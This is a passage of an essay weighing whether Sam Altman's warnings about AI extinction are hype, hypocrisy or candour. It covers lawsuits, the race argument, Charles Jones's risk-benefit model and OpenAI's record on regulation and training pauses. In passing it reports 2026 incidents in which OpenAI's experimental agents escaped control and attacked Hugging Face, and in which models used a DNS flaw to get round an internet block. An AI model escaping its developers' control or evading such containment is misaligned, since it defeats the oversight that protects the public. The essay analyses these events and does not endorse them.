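A better form of the hype charge doesn't require Altman to have invented his fears. He may have stressed extinction while doing so brought OpenAI money and support, then played it down once customers and investors preferred a more optimistic message. The journalist who reported the employee's account accepts much of this. He thinks OpenAI has probably gained more from the hype than any other company, and that Altman dropped the subject when it became inconvenient. But he guesses that Altman meant what he said in 2015. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about how superintelligent machines could destroy us, had come out the year before, and many people in Altman's circle took it seriously.

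The explanations would lead us to expect different behaviour.

| If Altman was... | When he would warn | Whom he would warn | What he would say in private |
|---|---|---|---|
| selling fear | once he had a product | mainly buyers, investors and regulators | that he wasn't much worried |
| using a real or borrowed fear when it suited him | while it brought support | whoever might respond well | perhaps the same, perhaps not |
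| being candid | before he had a product, and more or less as the evidence changed | most audiences, in similar terms | much the same as in public |

The timing of Altman's early warnings is strong evidence against the idea that he was only selling fear. His calmer statements of 2024 and 2025, however, fit opportunism well. In a Fox News interview from around that period, asked about a tool that decides to take over, he replied that the internet is already smarter than any of us and that society knows how to deal with such things. When he wrote his 2015 posts, he would have found this answer feeble. But he may have grown more hopeful since then, so the change of tone doesn't show whether he was being opportunistic or candid.

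His choice of audience is less helpful. He spoke of catastrophe to software developers, venture capitalists, senators and podcast listeners, but his tone varied a good deal. He seems to have tailored his message somewhat, since his essays, which he could plan in advance, were more cheerful than his conversation.

The employee's account of private talk is anonymous and concerns AI founders in general. One story from inside OpenAI points the other way, though it isn't about Altman. Alexander quotes a New Yorker report in which Page Hedley, OpenAI's ethics adviser in 2017, recalled proposing a coalition of labs to avoid an arms race. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how the company would raise more money and win. People in those meetings could easily have been both sincerely afraid and commercially ambitious.

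### What the warnings cost in 2026

Alexander also argues that the warnings would be "incredibly dumb" as corporate plots. The stock market provided a rough test on Monday 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman backed him. CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq fell 147 points. Roytburg reported in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (2026) that Nvidia lost more than 3% that morning and an index of chipmakers almost 6%, while Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose by between 1% and 2%. One analyst explained to her that if progress slowed, the big buyers of chips could stop building data centres and profit from the ones they had.

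The fall in share prices was a poor test for OpenAI, whose shares were not publicly traded. Investors were also reacting to oil above $108 a barrel and rising interest rates, and they were responding more to a proposed slowdown than to the danger that prompted it. But the fall makes it hard to argue that frightening talk reliably benefits the whole industry.

The public's reaction has been worse. *Data Center Backlash Has Officially Rattled Sam Altman* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Altman told Time in August, "People are pretty negative on AI." In September, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that when AI companies describe how powerful their systems could become, people naturally ask why they are racing to build them. OpenAI's head of global policy, Chris Lehane, had already called some of the conversation irresponsible after an attack on Altman's home. Gizmodo was unimpressed by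 his criticism because the industry's executives had spent years telling everyone how scary AI was, partly as a sales tactic.

It is uncertain how much of the hostility comes from talk of doom. People also object to data centres over electricity bills and water supplies. Amodei, quoted by Willison (2026), thinks the fairest criticism is that AI companies haven't yet delivered the benefits they promised. He thinks curing cancer would win back more trust than better messaging.

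Even if the warnings are bad for business now, that doesn't show why Altman gave them in 2015 or 2023. His motive depended on what he expected at the time. In January 2023 he could have expected fear to bring attention, as it did, without foreseeing a backlash three years later. Likewise, the attention OpenAI received in 2023 doesn't prove that he was seeking it.

His recent warnings are better evidence of candour, because he knew the public had turned against AI when he gave them. On 30 November 2026, according to Landymore, Altman called for limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people. He wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than surrender humanity's control over the future. If he had gone quiet about extinction to please customers, he would have had reason to stay quiet, unless he had decided that a worried public and its lawmakers would now reward caution.

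## Is it hypocritical to say this and build AI anyway?

People who call Altman a hypocrite rarely set out the charge step by step, but it rests on three claims:

1. Altman thinks there is a serious chance that advanced AI will kill everyone.
2. Nobody who thought so could in good conscience help to build it.
3. Altman runs a company whose purpose is to build it.

Critics who call the warnings hype argue that Altman can't believe AI could end the world, because he is building it. Others think he does believe it and is acting against his conscience. Anyone who wants to defend him while granting that he is sincere has to argue that building AI can be justified even for someone who believes it could end the world.

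That claim depends on how likely extinction is. Hardly anyone would dispute it if the odds were even, or accept it if they were one in a billion. Read literally, Altman's 2015 remark meant that he thought extinction more likely than not, but he now thinks it improbable.

People who call Altman a hypocrite can also mean three different things. Some mean that he doesn't believe his warnings, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote before OpenAI existed. Others mean that he believes them and is reckless. He could be reckless and still be completely candid, and the more sincerely he meant the 2015 remark, the worse he looks. The third accusation is that he says one thing and does another, and only this is hypocrisy in the ordinary sense. None of the three would make his warnings false.

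### The remark as evidence in court

On 12 November 2026, four American nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in San Francisco. They were Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to the Associated Press's *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026).

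The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* believe the warnings, unlike the critics who call them hype. They write that the companies give "terrifying and intolerably high odds" of devastation, and add, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong." Paragraph 7 quotes the 2015 remark, including the part about great companies, as one of several admissions. It also cites Altman's blog post about the greatest threat to humanity and his comments to the New Yorker about preparing for disaster.

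The plaintiffs trimmed some of these quotations. They cite SIEPR's article for the 2015 remark but drop "I think that" and "sort of", so Altman sounds surer than he does in their own source. They also say he prepares for survival because AI might attack us, but leave out the threat he listed first, a synthetic virus.

Even quoted in full, the remark is weak evidence about OpenAI's models, because Altman was an investor talking about AI in general. It can help show that he knew of the danger before he started the company, but not how large the danger is. The plaintiffs have better evidence in the incidents of 2026, such as the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI discovered only days later, and an agent getting into an Australian government health database.

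The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful, including developing AGI at all, letting AI systems improve themselves, and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled, and there seems to have been no ruling since.

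California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI separately a few days after the nonprofits. His case is closer to hypocrisy in the ordinary sense. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. He writes that OpenAI's "self-serving statements" about the attack have evoked "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI, when the attack was a foreseeable result of careless testing.

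If the nonprofits' suit leads courts to treat an executive's warnings as admissions, other executives will have a good reason not to give any.

### If OpenAI didn't build it, would someone else?

The usual answer to the charge of recklessness is the race argument, which holds that others will build dangerous AI anyway, so careful developers should be in front. If this is right, someone who fears an AI disaster could build AI in good conscience to make that disaster less likely.

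The argument works only if others would build AI anyway, if the developer who joins is more careful than they are, and if joining doesn't make everyone hurry. The last condition is easy to forget. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% if a careless company leads and 10% if a careful one does. A careful company with an even chance of taking the lead would cut the overall risk to 15%. But if its arrival made everyone rush, adding six percentage points whichever company led, the overall risk would be 21%, higher than if it had stayed out. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

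Every company can also argue that it is the careful one, and they can't all be right. OpenAI's claim became weaker in July. According to Bonta, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

The nonprofits deny that anyone has to build the technology. They argue that no other industry is allowed to treat its own unsafe products as "inevitable", least of all products that could kill us all. This is a good answer to a company that cites its American rivals as a reason to build, since a court or a legislature could stop them all, but it is weaker if the company cites China, because a judge in San Francisco cannot restrain China.

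President Trump gave China as his reason for not "putting on brakes", as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). He said America was leading China "by a lot", but a large lead is a reason to think America could slow down without falling behind. In the same week, he and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about AI's dangers, so some cooperation is evidently possible.

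Companies that agree to slow down together risk antitrust suits. In September 2026, one such suit accused OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development, possibly harming their paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Within two months of that suit, OpenAI also faced a lawsuit for not stopping development.

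The race argument is a reason for governments to set the pace of AI development. Someone who sincerely believes it should welcome rules that bind every developer, because such rules would remove the reason to race. Altman asked for such rules in 2015.

### Does gradual release help?

At the StrictlyVC event, Altman defended gradual release as a way to give society time to adapt. This is a good reason to release a finished model instead of keeping it secret, but a weaker reason to build the next one. People can only adapt to systems they know about. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models, and Bonta alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes its usual safeguards from such models while training and testing them. ChatGPT users could have learned little about those models from using the public ones.

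Gradual release also helps only if somebody uses the time it provides. Almost four years after ChatGPT came out, Congress had not passed a law on AI, as Quiroz-Gutierrez noted in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’* (2026). Gradual release has probably made the public and lawmakers take AI more seriously than they would have if OpenAI had worked in secret. But the faster the models improve, the less time people have to adjust to each one.

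### Are the benefits worth the risk?

Altman could also say that AI's benefits are large enough to justify some risk of extinction. Charles Jones, the economist whose work SIEPR introduced with the 2015 remark, tried to work out how much risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), he imagines a planner who chooses for everyone how many years to run a powerful AI. Each year of use makes everyone 10% richer and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. After T years, incomes have grown by a factor of e^(0.1T), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−0.01T).

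The answer depends on how much extra income is worth to people who already have plenty. Jones starts with logarithmic utility, under which each doubling of income adds the same amount to wellbeing, however rich the person is. He gives death a value of zero. In the American figures he uses, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth roughly six years of consumption.

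On this scale, life at today's income scores 6, and each year of AI-driven growth adds 0.1. In the first year, the planner gains 0.1 and takes a 1% chance of losing 6, an expected loss of 0.06, so the gamble is worth taking. As people become richer they have more to lose, and the planner stops when life scores 10, because 1% of 10 is 0.1, the same amount another year of growth would add.

Raising the score from 6 to 10 takes 40 years. Incomes are then e^4, or about 55, times higher, and the chance of survival is e^(−0.4), or 67%. The planner has accepted a one-in-three chance of extinction for an expected score of 0.67 × 10, or 6.7, which is only about 12% higher than the 6 from never using the AI.

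The result is fragile. If the yearly risk is 2%, the first year costs 0.12 and gains only 0.1, so the planner never switches the AI on. The answer also changes sharply if extra income loses its value faster. Economists measure this with a number, γ (gamma), which is 1 for logarithmic utility. When γ is 2, life on Jones's scale can never score more than 7, even with infinite income, so someone who already has 6 has little left to gamble for. With a yearly risk of 1%, Jones gets these results:

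| γ | Years of running the AI | Income multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

Jones then considers a one-time risk taken when the AI is switched on. With γ at 2, the planner would accept a risk of up to 4.9% in return for 10% annual growth, and only 7.1% for immediate infinite income. But if AI also halved the death rate, raising the average lifespan from 100 years to 200, the limit would rise to 29%, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra income does.

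Few of these cases would justify the risk in Altman's 2015 remark. Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" would be barely acceptable if AI doubled lifespans, even if all of that 25% were extinction. Justifying a risk above 50% would require either something close to logarithmic utility and very large gains, or longer lives and much more weight on the distant future. Jones finds it unappealing that, under logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite income.

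Jones calls his yearly risks of 1% and 2% "completely made up", and he doesn't offer the model as a verdict on AI. He also leaves out safety research, and points out that it might be best to delay using the AI until the risk is lower. This omission matters a great deal for Altman's defence because, if research can reduce the danger, most of the benefits will still be available later. Large benefits are then a reason to build AI eventually, but not necessarily now.

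### Who agreed to the gamble?

Jones's model assumes that a planner acts for everybody and that everybody's income grows at the same rate. OpenAI's executives don't represent everyone, and nothing guarantees that the gains will be shared. In the 40-year example, someone whose income never rose would face the same one-in-three chance of dying and get nothing for it. Jones told SIEPR that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

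Jones's calculations don't suggest that everyone would refuse, though. In his model, poor people should be more willing than rich people to take the risk, because they gain more from an extra dollar, if the money reaches them. The model also implies that Altman, judged by income alone, should be among the most cautious people in the world.

No society waits for unanimous consent before it allows something dangerous. People drive cars past pedestrians who never agreed to it, and a ban on advanced AI would also harm people, such as patients the technology might have cured. But voters can change traffic laws, and a car crash doesn't kill everyone. The objection about consent is therefore strongest when AI companies write their own rules, and much weaker when an elected government has set them.

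### What has OpenAI done?

OpenAI had a chance to accept such terms in 2024. SB 1047, a California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI opposed it, saying that the federal government should make such rules. The governor vetoed the bill. A company can reasonably prefer national rules, and it can want regulation without supporting every bill. But there was no federal law to take the bill's place, and Altman had once wanted governments to regulate every developer. OpenAI's opposition to the bill supports the accusation that he says one thing and does another better than anything else the company has done.

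OpenAI has since moved partway back toward supporting regulation. In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it backed another California law, SB 53, which requires companies to publish safety frameworks and report any loss of control over a model. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote that OpenAI also asked for the law to cover monitoring during development. Amodei wants to go further and create a regulator like the one for aviation, with the power to block or reverse a release. That resembles the agency Altman proposed in 2015, but OpenAI now calls for "lighter-touch" regulation, according to Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman says people need to accept 'some bad things'*.

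OpenAI has also paused training twice. After the Hugging Face attack, it stopped some of its training for two weeks, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned runs, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026), OpenAI paused training again in September because experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach outside services. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days.

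The pauses are evidence that the warnings are more than talk, since idle time is expensive for a company in a race. But both were short and came after something had gone wrong. Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which may have contributed to the second pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as slowing or pausing some work and added, "But neither is stopping." It also reported that Altman had said OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

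In his September interview with Shontell, Altman said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, a standard that would require stopping in some circumstances, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. OpenAI's would have to show that people could control and monitor the model and that it was aligned with what they intended. Fortune published the interview on 15 September, and the second pause began about five days later. Either OpenAI had a safety case for the models that got round its internet block, and the case was wrong, or it was training them without one. Altman may have been describing a standard that the company had yet to meet.

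Altman's most criticized comment came in October, on Politico's podcast *Decoded*. Asked how his view of AI rules differed from Amodei's, he said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the benefits and people's agency. He was talking about hacks, scams and misuse, and said he would not give up broad access to AI to prevent all of them, because people would do far more good with it than harm. He wanted to accept "bounded risks" that people understand, "but don't accept, like, the really catastrophic risk". Many readers saw only a headline, and after the 2015 remark it was easy to mistake the comment for indifference to mass death.

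The comment is therefore consistent with his warnings about extinction, and most people already accept a similar trade-off with cars and the internet. Altman contrasted it with the idea that a single lab in San Francisco should keep the technology and hand out the benefits. That idea is easy to reject, and it differs from Amodei's proposal for a regulator.

Telling the two kinds of risk apart in advance is a harder problem. The Hugging Face attack was both a major hack, which Altman counts among the bad things worth accepting, and a loss of control, one of the two dangers he had named in September. OpenAI didn't expect the attack or notice it while it was happening, so it could hardly have judged beforehand whether the risk was bounded.
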